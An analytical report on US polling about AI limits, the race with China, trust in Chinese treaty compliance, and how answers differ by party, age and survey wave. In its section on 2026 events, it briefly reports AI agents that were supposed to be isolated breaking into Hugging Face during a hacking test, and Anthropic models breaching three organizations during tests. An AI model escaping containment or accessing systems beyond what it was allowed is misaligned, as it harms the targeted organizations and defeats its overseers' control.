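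Naming China doesn't seem to be enough to turn people against limits. Gallup and Fox News both set caution against speed, and only Fox News mentioned China, but 80% chose caution in each poll. Fox News found more support for speed, 19% against Gallup's 9%, possibly because it seems not to have offered a "not sure" option. In Gallup's poll, 11% were unsure, while only 1% in Fox News's poll chose neither side. The polls also differed in sample and other wording, so the match may come from effects that cancel out.

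Opposition to AI limits is higher in poll questions where limits might let China take the lead. It runs from 9% to 23% in the five questions without this risk, excluding the second asking in 2024, and from 26% to 43% in the five questions with it that have published figures. Support for limits is generally lower in the second group, at 35% to 55% compared with 50% to 86% in the first. Politico's question may not belong in the second group, but leaving it out changes neither of that group's ranges.

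### Differences that wording can explain

Much of the gap between the top and bottom of the table probably comes from loaded words, such as Gallup's "safety", RMG Research's "strict" and Public First's "letting".

The surveys also started from different levels of support. In the survey by Dupont and colleagues, about a third of respondents wanted a slowdown when the question left China out, and 35% chose responsible development when the trade-off was a Chinese lead. These may not be the same people, but mentioning the trade-off may have put off few of those who wanted a slowdown. The 35% is much lower than the 72% who chose slowing down in AIPI's first poll, partly because AIPI's poll had no middle option.

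Many of the same respondents also agreed easily with the statements put to them. Majorities backed ten policies on AI, including rules for companies, but 60% also agreed that the country should move cautiously before creating new laws, to avoid unintended consequences. These opinions are compatible, but a pollster who asked only one of the two questions would report that the public was either eager for rules or wary of them.

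The table leaves out Pew Research Center's and RAND's ratings of leading in AI itself. Subtracting one of those ratings from a trade-off result would not give the effect of China. It is a coincidence that 43% told Pew that leading in AI was extremely or very important and 43% chose the frontier in Public First's poll.

### Differences that remain

Opposition to limits is higher in every question where America might fall behind. Slanted wording doesn't easily explain this, because the pollsters had different interests. America's New Majority Project set out to show the force of the Chinese threat, but AIPI campaigns for caution, and its question about shared standards fits the same pattern.

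The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. The ten or twelve questions differ in several ways at once, so they can't isolate the effect. The best single estimate is the 16-point drop in the America's New Majority Project poll, though some of that drop probably had nothing to do with China. The 2018 nationalist text, tested in a better-designed study, moved opinion by at most 5 points. An effect between those figures would fit both, and would reduce Gallup's 80% to a smaller majority. A shift of that size could reverse the result only in a survey that started near an even split, as Public First's seems to have done.

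The Public First and Change Research results are the hardest to reconcile. Both surveys asked about limiting AI at the risk of China taking the lead, but 35% accepted this in Public First's survey and a majority did in Change Research's. Change Research asked about "stricter rules" and a lead that America would "potentially" lose, which is gentler than slowing down and letting China take over. It also polled registered voters two years later. Opinion may have moved in that time, or the gentler wording may account for the whole difference. Change Research did not publish its exact percentage, so the size of the gap is unknown. A majority of 51% would make it 16 points, and one of 65% would make it 30.

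## Whether Americans would back a deal they expect China to break

A treaty that slowed AI development in both countries would work only if China complied, and most Americans doubt it would. The dispute is about whether this doubt would make them reject a treaty.

### How deep the distrust goes

The most direct evidence comes from the May 2024 poll of 2,000 registered voters for America's New Majority Project. The pollsters asked how much voters trusted the Chinese Communist Party to "comply with potential international agreements to put limits on the ...". Of those polled, 4% had a great deal of trust, 14% had some, 74% had none and 9% did not know.

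The poll offered two degrees of trust but only one of distrust, so voters who thought China would probably cheat, but might not, had no option that fit and may have chosen "no trust". The pollsters also named the Chinese Communist Party, which sounds more hostile to Americans than "China". Both decisions probably raised the share who chose "no trust", but not by enough to change the overall picture.

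Pew Research Center offered a fuller scale in March 2025, when it surveyed 3,605 adults from its probability panel. As Poushter, Fagan and Corichi (2025), in *How People Around the World View AI*, report, Pew asked, "How much trust do you have in each of the following countries and organizations". The question then gave the task, which was "to regulate the use of artificial intelligence effectively". The answers on three of them were:

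| | A lot of trust | Some trust | Not too much | None at all | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 8% | 37% | 32% | 15% | 9% |
| European Union | 6% | 36% | 25% | 15% | 16% |
| China | 2% | 11% | 26% | 49% | 11% |

Pew's combined figures, calculated before rounding, are 44% trust and 47% distrust for the United States, 43% trust and 40% distrust for the European Union, and 13% trust and 76% distrust for China. About a third of the people who distrusted China said they had "not too much" trust rather than none at all. If voters felt much the same in 2024, many of the 74% doubted that China would keep its word but were not certain that it would cheat.

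People in other countries share the suspicion to a lesser degree. Across the 25 countries Pew surveyed, the median share who distrusted China on AI regulation was 60%. In every country, people with a favorable view of China were more likely to trust it with AI. The answers may therefore reflect feelings about China in general more than knowledge of how it regulates AI.

### Regulating AI at home and keeping a treaty

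Pew's 76% measures distrust in China to regulate AI effectively, which is different from expecting China to cheat on a treaty. Nearly half of Americans have little or no trust in their own country to regulate AI effectively, but few of them can mean that Washington would sign a treaty and secretly break it. They are more likely to think that Congress is slow or that AI companies are too powerful. Doubts about whether a government can regulate effectively may concern its competence or its independence from industry as much as its honesty.

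An American might also trust China to regulate AI but not to keep a treaty. That person might believe that Beijing controls its companies tightly enough to enforce strict rules on chatbots, but would let its military ignore the treaty. Someone else might expect Chinese officials to try honestly to keep a treaty but fail to supervise every laboratory.

Verification can help with only one of these doubts. Inspectors could, in principle, check whether a country was training AI systems larger than a treaty allowed, but they could not make a foreign government write good rules for its own citizens. America's New Majority Project measured the kind of distrust that inspections might reduce, but its 74% applies to an agreement with no stated means of checking.

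### Refusal, cheating and inspection

China could refuse to sign a limit, or sign it and cheat. The United States would know about a refusal before committing to anything, whereas cheating might stay hidden for years. People could reasonably respond differently to the two, so a pollster would need to ask about each.

China might refuse a deal. In CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*, from September 2026, Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment says that China's government has rejected calls to slow AI down. It regards them as an American effort "to assert its technological dominance". But China's president, Xi Jinping, warned in June of a "loss of control" of the technology, and in July he called on countries to work together to keep it under human control. Beijing might therefore sign a safety agreement and still refuse a slowdown. It may face little pressure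 at home to accept international rules, since Chinese respondents in the seven-country experiment described in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* preferred national regulation.

American polls on whether people would still want a pause, a treaty or safety rules if China refused to sign or broke its word are hard to find, if any exist. The accounts Goddard quotes of the September 2026 CBS News and Politico polls mention no such question. The closest poll questions each cover part of the issue.

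The best substitute for a question about China refusing to join is the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 question on shared safety standards. The standards won 55% support even though voters read the objection that China would carry on without restrictions. That is encouraging for supporters of an agreement, but safety standards would be a smaller sacrifice than a halt, and China's absence was presented as an opponent's claim, which voters could disbelieve.

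Among the American polls, the Maryland survey comes closest to testing the effect of verification. The Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)* found that 74% favored an autonomous weapons treaty that included a UN agency to monitor and enforce it. Every respondent judged the treaty with the agency, so the survey can't show how much of the support depended on it.

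An experiment in six countries did vary enforcement. Gallego, Kuo and Raviv, in *Mass Politics of Global AI Governance*, surveyed 45,135 adults in the United States, Britain, Germany, Japan, India and China between June and August 2024. Respondents compared pairs of invented proposals for governing AI internationally. The proposals differed at random in four ways:

- the number of countries taking part, from 40 to 160 out of 195;
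- who led the drafting: the UN, the European Union, the United States, China, or India and Brazil;
- whether enforcement was global, multilateral, domestic or absent;
- the problem the agreement dealt with, such as misinformation or autonomous weapons.

With all six countries pooled, people liked broad participation most. They also supported some form of enforcement and preferred the UN as leader. This fits the idea that people want an agreement that can make its members comply.

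The results are preliminary, and a pooled preference may not hold in the United States. Enforcement also differs from verification, because an agency could have the power to punish cheating but no way to detect it. None of the four features specified whether China had signed or would comply, so the experiment can't show how Americans react when they expect a particular rival to cheat.

### The argument that distrust would sink a treaty

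People who doubt that a treaty could keep its support argue that the popular poll questions leave out the risk of cheating. In the poll for the Nuclear Threat Initiative and ReThink Media, 85% preferred cooperating with China on AI risks to winning the race, but the published accounts of the poll mention no warning that China might cheat. A voter who expects cheating would expect a limit on both countries to stop only the United States. When Public First asked Americans in 2024 whether they would slow down and let China take the lead, only 35% agreed.

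In a real debate, opponents of a treaty would surely argue that China would break it. House Speaker Mike Johnson already says that rushing AI regulations into law would mean the United States "will lose the race to China", CBS News reports. He was talking about domestic rules, but he could make a stronger version of the argument against a treaty by adding that China had signed it in bad faith.

There is a little direct evidence for this view. America's New Majority Project asked the same question about limits on American developers twice, and support fell from 66% to 50%. In between, it asked about trust in Chinese compliance and about a Chinese lead. Some of the drop may have come from the trust question, but the poll can't show how much. The limits also didn't involve a treaty, where doubts about compliance should matter more because a treaty is meant to bind the other side.

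However, some voters in the same poll supported limits despite distrusting China. Since 74% had no trust that China would comply and 50% chose limits the second time, at least 24% did both (74 + 50 − 100). The true share could be as high as 50%.

A similar calculation weakens the claim that the 85% had not considered cheating. If opinion was the same in that poll and the 2024 one, at least 59% of voters have no trust in China to comply and still prefer cooperation. The figure is rough, because the polls were two years apart and "cooperation" could mean very little. But it suggests that most voters would hear nothing new in a warning about Chinese cheating. The warning could still change some answers, because people don't always consider everything they believe when they answer a survey question.

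### The argument that people back treaties with rivals they distrust

The opposing argument is that treaties exist because governments distrust each other. A person can expect some cheating and still prefer an agreement to an unlimited race.

A simple calculation shows when this makes sense. Let *p* be the chance, in a voter's opinion, that China keeps the agreement. Let *B* be the benefit to the United States if both countries stop, and *L* the loss if it stops while China secretly carries on, both compared with having no agreement. The agreement is worth signing if

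*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *L*

which is the same as

*p* > *L* / (*B* + *L*)

If the benefit and the loss are equally large, the voter needs to think that China is more likely than not to comply. If inspectors would catch cheating early and the United States could then leave, so that the loss is only a quarter of the benefit, the break-even chance of compliance is 20% (0.25 divided by 1.25). Verification can win over a voter whose opinion of China hasn't changed, because it reduces the harm from cheating.

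By the same calculation, people who see no chance that China will comply should reject the agreement if they think stopping alone would be a loss. But some Americans want AI to slow down whatever China does. They would see stopping alone as a gain, so Chinese cheating would be no reason for them to reject a deal. Few voters make such calculations, but distrust of China does not by itself determine whether someone would back a deal. That also depends on what they think the United States would lose by stopping alone, and pollsters have not measured the two views together.

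Some evidence suggests that people can worry about China and still trust international bodies. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) analyzes another question from the RAND survey of spring 2025, which asked whom people would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI systems. The most common answer was "none of the above", but more than half of those who chose another option picked either a multinational partnership or a partnership between government and business.

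They then tested whether people more concerned about Chinese leadership in AI chose differently, holding age, sex, income and other views constant. Each extra point of concern on the 0-to-10 scale raised the odds of choosing the US government over "none of the above" by about 14%, and the odds of choosing private firms by about 11%. It lowered the odds of choosing a multinational partnership by about 4%, which could be chance. So concern about China draws some people toward the US government and private firms, but does not clearly put them off international bodies. However, a "multinational partnership" could consist entirely of allies, and running AI systems is a different job from policing a treaty.

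Americans' general support for international agreements is a poor guide to whether they would back a deal they expect China to break, because most agreements are with friendlier countries. For example, the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Americans Broadly Favorable to Participating in International Agreements* reports that 66% of Americans want the United States to join the Pacific trade pact that replaced the Trans-Pacific Partnership, but China is not a member of that pact.

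Arms control with Russia is a better comparison. Two 2026 YouGov polls, one on New START and one on views of Russia, imply that most Americans want a new nuclear treaty with a government they see as hostile, even though Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023.

But neither poll shows how many people thought Russia would break a new treaty. Someone may see Russia as an enemy and still expect it to keep an agreement that protects both countries. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether Americans would back a deal they expect the other side to break.

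It also applies only partly to AI. Missiles and bombers are large objects that satellites can often see and inspectors can count, while powerful AI systems are trained in data centers that may also do ordinary commercial work. A voter could therefore trust inspectors to find a missile but doubt that they would find a forbidden AI system. Cheating could also bring a larger advantage. A country that secretly built a few extra warheads would gain little while both sides could still destroy each other, but many people expect a lead in AI to be worth much more.

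The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran is a less useful comparison, even though it relied on inspections of a government that many Americans distrusted. Iran limited its nuclear program in exchange for eased sanctions, but the United States did not limit its own weapons. Americans who backed the agreement while expecting Iran to cheat risked easing sanctions without getting those limits in return. An AI agreement would put their own country's progress at risk, so even strong support for the Iran agreement would not show that Americans would back an AI agreement they expected China to break.

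### A question that would fill the gap

A split-sample experiment could test both arguments. Everyone would first read the same description:

"Some people have proposed an agreement under which the United States and China would both stop building AI systems more powerful than today's. Supporters say this would give scientists time to make AI safe. Opponents say it would delay new medicines and economic growth."

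The pollster would then divide the sample at random into three groups:

- **Group A** would read nothing more.
- **Group B** would also read: "Opponents say that China would secretly break the agreement and take the lead in AI."
- **Group C** would read the same sentence as Group B, followed by: "International inspectors would check data centers in both countries, and either country could leave the agreement if they found cheating."

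All three groups would then answer two questions, "Would you support or oppose this agreement?" and "If both countries signed it, how likely is it that China would keep to it?" Group A's answers would show how many people back a deal they expect China to break. The difference between Groups A and B would measure the effect of mentioning the danger of cheating, and the difference between Groups B and C would measure the effect of verification.

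A pollster could add two follow-up questions. One would ask whether the United States should stop anyway, slow down or carry on as before if China refused to sign. The other would ask whether, if inspectors found that China had broken the agreement, the United States should leave at once or keep to the limits for a time while pressing China to comply. With 1,000 people in each group, a measured difference of more than about 4.4 points would probably not be chance, before allowing for weighting. The pollster would have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 6.3 points.

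## How answers differ by party and age, and over time

Republicans and Democrats disagree about the race with China. In June 2026, Pew Research Center found that 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats, counting people who lean toward each party, called it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI. Democrats were also more likely to think China was more advanced (43%, compared with 30% of Republicans), so their lower concern did not come from a belief that America was winning.

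The parties differ much less on whether to limit AI, at least in the polls of 2024 and 2025. In a June 2024 poll by the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) for TIME, 75% of each party chose caution over a race. In an earlier AIPI poll, 80% of Republicans and 75% of Democrats wanted to stop AI from quickly reaching superhuman abilities. The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation found that 75% of Republicans and 77% of Democrats favored a treaty against autonomous weapons.

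### Whether China divides the parties

The May 2024 poll for America's New Majority Project is the best test of whether mentioning China opens a gap between the parties, because voters answered the same question before and after two questions about China. The share who preferred limits on AI development fell from 66% to 50% among Republicans and from 64% to 50% among Democrats. The drops were almost the same even though Republicans were more worried about China. A Chinese lead was the greater risk for 47% of Republicans and 37% of Democrats, and 82% of Republicans and 66% of Democrats had no trust that the Chinese Communist Party would keep to an agreement.

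The AI Policy Institute's *Generic Toplines* (2026) reports a January 2026 survey of 2,830 likely voters. One question described a bill that would make AI companies harder to sue if they tested their systems for dangers before release, and included opponents' claim that this "could slow American AI development and let China get ahead". Voters favored the bill by 58% to 23%, with support from 59% of Republicans and 58% of Democrats. The wording may hide a party gap on testing, though, since Republicans who disliked the testing may have liked the protection from lawsuits.

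Clearer gaps appear in several questions from 2026 that don't mention China:

- AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) give the June results by party. In a choice between a temporary ban on more powerful AI and no regulation, 73% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans chose the ban.
- The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* topline report (2026) covers a probability panel at the University of Pennsylvania. In June and July, 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI.
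- About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans told the Associated Press and NORC in autumn 2026 that AI was developing too fast, according to the Los Angeles Times.
- In the May 2026 Fox News poll, Balara reports, voters split 51% to 49% between coordinating with other countries on AI regulation and acting independently. Six in ten Democrats wanted to coordinate, and six in ten Republicans wanted to act alone.

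In its report on the June survey, the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) calls partisan differences "negligible" and describes the 11-point gap on export controls as the widest in the study. The gap on the ban was 17 points, but AIPI left that question out of its chart of party differences. Its broader point still holds, since most Republicans also chose the ban.

| Poll | Answer counted | China named? | Republicans | Democrats |
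|---|---|---|---|---|
| America's New Majority Project, May 2024 | Limits on AI development | No | 66% | 64% |
| The same poll, second asking | Limits on AI development | In the questions just before | 50% | 50% |
| AIPI, June 2024, from TIME | Careful approach over being first | No | 75% | 75% |
| AI Policy Institute, January 2025 | Ban over no regulation | No | 48% | 47% |
| Program for Public Consultation, 2025 | Treaty against autonomous weapons | No | 75% | 77% |
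| AI Policy Institute, January 2026 | Less liability for companies that test | Yes | 59% | 58% |
| Fox News, May 2026, from Balara | Coordinating with other countries | No | About 40% | About 60% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Ban over no regulation | No | 56% | 73% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Shared safety standards | Yes | 49% | 55% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 | Government has done too little | No | 58% | 80% |
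| AP and NORC, autumn 2026, from the Los Angeles Times | AI is developing too fast | No | About half | About three-quarters |

Mentioning China doesn't explain which questions divide the parties. The six-point difference on shared standards could be chance in a sample of that size, even though the question had opponents arguing that China would carry on without restrictions. The large gaps come from other features of the questions. Annenberg asked people to judge the government's record while a Republican president was in office, and Fox News asked about working with foreign governments, which Republicans may dislike whatever the subject.

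Republicans do seem less willing to accept limits when the question says a limit would mean America losing its lead. Swartz reports a "clear partisan difference" in the April 2026 Change Research poll, which asked about ceding the lead to China, though more Republicans still wanted stricter rules than opposed them. In the December 2025 Fox News poll, Democrats were more likely than Republicans to choose careful development over staying ahead of China, although Balara notes that majorities of every group did so. Goddard quotes Politico's finding in September 2026 that Trump's voters in particular put keeping the lead first. None of these accounts gives party percentages for the question, so the size of the gap is unclear.

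Politico's earlier article on Trump's AI agenda reports that about three in four Trump voters wanted either strict rules or broad principles for companies to follow, while 13% wanted the federal government to stay out of regulating AI. Trump voters split evenly, at 42% each, on whether AI's benefits outweigh its risks.

Republicans may care more about who bears the burden of a rule than about how strict it is. They have been more willing than Democrats to support rules that would hold China back. In AIPI's June 2026 survey, 72% of Republicans and 61% of Democrats supported export controls on AI for China, Russia and other adversaries. TIME reported a similar gap in 2024, when 73% of Republicans and 59% of Democrats wanted to make it illegal to export powerful AI models to such countries.

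### Older voters and China

Age separates people more sharply than party once China is in the question. In Pew's June 2026 survey, the share who called American leadership in AI extremely or very important rose steadily with age:

- 26% of people aged 18 to 29
- 37% of those aged 30 to 49
- 51% of those aged 50 to 64
- 56% of those aged 65 and over

The May 2024 poll shows whether this concern changes what people want done. America's New Majority Project published both rounds of its question by generation:

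| Generation | Limits, first asking | Limits, after the China questions | Speed, first asking | Speed, after the China questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baby boomers and older | 73% | 52% | 14% | 30% |
| Generation X | 65% | 46% | 16% | 36% |
| Millennials | 60% | 50% | 25% | 33% |
| Generation Z | 55% | 53% | 34% | 35% |

Support for limits fell by 21 points among baby boomers and by two among Generation Z. The oldest voters began 18 points more supportive of limits than the youngest and ended level with them. Nearly all of the national decline therefore came from people older than Generation Z, especially those over about 45.

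One explanation is that fewer of the youngest voters see China as the bigger danger. America's New Majority Project found that 23% of them did, compared with 49% of baby boomers. More of the youngest voters also already favored speed, so fewer could move toward it.

But data quality may account for some of the pattern. In the same poll, 16% of Generation Z said they had a great deal of trust in the Chinese Communist Party to keep to limits and another 33% said they had some, which is hard to believe. Opt-in samples are least reliable for people under 30, and respondents who click without reading would dilute any real shift. Voters under 30 were also only 15% of the sample, or about 300 people, so a change of up to about 8 points among them could be chance. The fall among baby boomers was far larger than that.

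Fox News polls, which use random samples, support the idea that China matters more to older voters. In May 2026, when the choice was between protecting the public and promoting innovation, 88% of voters aged 65 and over chose protection, compared with 66% of those under 30. But in December 2025, when the choice was between careful development and staying ahead of China, voters under 30 were more likely than those 65 and over to choose careful development. Balara gives no percentages by age for the December question, and each poll had only about 1,000 respondents.

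Polls differ on how views of AI in general vary with age. AIPI describes age as the widest demographic split in its June 2026 survey, with 41% of voters under 35 more concerned than excited about AI, against 73% of those 65 and over. The Annenberg survey found the opposite pattern, with 47% of adults under 30 expecting AI to affect the country negatively over ten years, compared with 30% of those 65 and over. The AP and NORC poll also found more concern about the pace of AI among people under 30 than among people over 60. Annenberg's panel is a probability sample and AIPI's is not, which is a reason to trust Annenberg more on young people. Sampling can't fully explain the difference, though, because Fox News' *Too Fast, Too Unchecked?* (2026) reports from a random sample of voters that those 65 and over were likelier than those under 30 to say the use of AI was moving too fast.

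Young people may dislike AI without being especially keen on regulating it. In the AIPI survey, 50% of voters under 35 preferred required federal reviews of advanced AI to voluntary ones, compared with 65% of all voters. But Annenberg found that 74% of adults under 30 said the government had done too little, compared with 70% of those 65 and over.

### The same questions, asked again

To show that opinion has changed, a pollster has to ask the same kind of sample the same question twice. AIPI has come closest, with forced-choice questions it asked in January 2025, January 2026 and June 2026. Each cell below gives the figures in the order the options are named.

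| Choice | January 2025 | January 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety standards or no regulation | 73–7, with 20% not sure | 81–8, with 11% not sure | 78–8, with 14% not sure |
| Ban or no regulation | 48–18, with 34% not sure | 62–20, with 18% not sure | 63–17, with 19% not sure |
| Safety standards or ban | 58–20, with 22% not sure | 64–22, with 14% not sure | 66–21, with 13% not sure |

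AIPI changed both the wording and the sample after January 2025, so the 15-point rise in support for a ban may not reflect a real trend. The 2025 safety standards included a government board that certified models. The 2026 version dropped the board and required the standards to keep AI from "evading human control". The ban covered systems "larger" than today's in 2025 and "more powerful" ones in 2026, which sounds more alarming. AIPI did not describe the 1,228 people it interviewed in 2025 as voters, while both 2026 samples consisted of likely voters, and AIPI gave less weight to those who failed attention checks.

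Likely voters tend to follow politics, so fewer of them should be unsure, and the unsure share did drop sharply. Among people who picked a side, 91% chose standards over no regulation in all three surveys, while the share who chose the ban rose from 73% to 76% and then 79%. About ten points of the ban's 15-point gain therefore come from fewer people being unsure.

The remaining rise came from Democrats. Among Democrats who picked a side, the share choosing a ban over no regulation went from 70% in January 2025 to 82% a year later and 87% in June 2026. Among Republicans it went from 73% to 71% and 70%. Both parties read the same words in each survey, so the new wording doesn't easily explain why only Democrats moved. Democrats may have come to associate "no regulation" with Trump. AIPI finished the first survey the day after his inauguration, before his administration had published a plan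 opposing AI regulation.

Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds* was the first published account of the January 2025 survey. It overstated the result by saying the public would rather "halt AI development entirely" than leave it unchecked. The ban would have stopped only systems larger than existing ones, and the 48% who supported it were not a majority.

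The two 2026 surveys are a fairer comparison because AIPI barely changed the wording and both sampled likely voters. Support for standards, and for a ban rather than no regulation, changed by three points or less in five months. The margin of error for the difference is almost five points, so there is no sign that opinion shifted.

Answers to identically worded questions may not be comparable if the questions before them differ. Support for export controls rose from 50% to 64% between the same two surveys. In January, the export question was the first one about AI. In June, it came after ten others about AI, most of them on safety reviews or losing control of the technology, which may have made voters readier to support restrictions of any kind.

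Annenberg avoided much of this problem by interviewing the same 1,241 adults twice, in February and March 2026 and again in June and July. Over those four months, opinions on regulation stayed roughly the same. The share who said the government had done too little to regulate AI went from 65% to 68%, which could be chance. Other opinions about AI can change quickly, though. Opposition to new data centers in people's own areas rose from 49% to 61%, too large a change to be chance.

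People's answers were fairly consistent between Annenberg's two waves, which is some evidence against the worry Rethink Priorities raised in 2023 that people make up their opinions about AI on the spot. Annenberg compared each person's answers to four questions, including what effect they expected AI to have on the country. The correlations between waves ran from 0.55 to 0.66, where 1 would mean perfectly stable answers and 0 would mean no relation. Annenberg didn't publish this figure for its question about regulation.

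In a December 2025 Fox News poll, 63% of voters were extremely or very worried about AI, up 7 points from two years earlier. The increase was 13 points among voters under 30 and 10 among Democrats. In January 2026, 63% of voters lacked confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI, a view Fox News describes as largely consistent since 2023.

No pollster seems to have repeated a question about accepting a Chinese lead. The only treaty question asked twice is Maryland's, on autonomous weapons, and its two samples differed.

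### Results that only look like a series

Change Research found majorities for stricter rules in both March 2025 and April 2026, which Swartz calls "a consistent pattern". He did not publish the percentages, and any change in them could reflect the new wording as easily as a shift in opinion, because the 2026 question described a worse downside to the rules.

The share of Americans who say AI is moving too fast may have changed little between 2023 and 2026. It was 49% in the Sentience Institute's 2023 poll and 64% in the AP and NORC's 2026 poll. But 19% of the Sentience Institute's respondents were uncertain, while the published AP and NORC answers leave almost no room for uncertain respondents. Among people who gave an opinion, the figures are 60% and 65%, and a gap that small could come from the different samples.

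Pollsters didn't agree with one another within 2026 either:

- In January, 60% of registered voters told Fox News that the *use* of AI was moving too quickly in the United States.
- In February, 63% of adults told Pew Research Center that AI was advancing too quickly, with 16% not sure.
- In May, an Economist/YouGov poll put the figure at 71%, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026).

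Differences in wording and panels are enough to explain the spread among these three numbers. The autumn figure of 64% is also evidence against an 11-point rise in alarm over four months.

### What 2026 may have changed

Pollsters asked most of the repeated questions before the events most likely to change people's minds. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a hacking test, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 agents had joined the attack. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organizations during tests, Anadolu Agency reported. By the autumn, leaders of the companies building the most advanced AI were calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up. Trump refused, citing the advantage China would gain, the Los Angeles Times reports.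 In late September, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on advanced AI, according to Axios.

These events could push opinion in different directions. The break-ins give people a reason to want limits whatever China does, while Trump's refusal may make a slowdown look like a partisan cause. The talks with Beijing might make limits on both countries seem more realistic, or persuade people that America need not act alone.

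Polls from autumn 2026 show a worried public, but not how much of the worry is new. An ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll from October 2026 found that 57% of Americans thought AI was bad for society and 42% thought it was good. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* breaks the results down by party and age. Among Democrats, 63% called AI bad for society, compared with 47% of Republicans. Adults under 30 were the most negative age group, with 65% calling it bad. A third of adults saw a high risk that AI would lead to human extinction, including 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans.

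In a survey of 1,000 registered voters at the end of September, the public affairs firm Bryson Gillette found that 58% opposed companies building AI smarter than humans at nearly everything (Mousicos, 2026, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*). It also found that 61% expected humans to keep little or no control over such a system. The published accounts of both polls give no earlier results for these questions, and neither mentions a question about accepting a Chinese lead or signing an agreement with Beijing.
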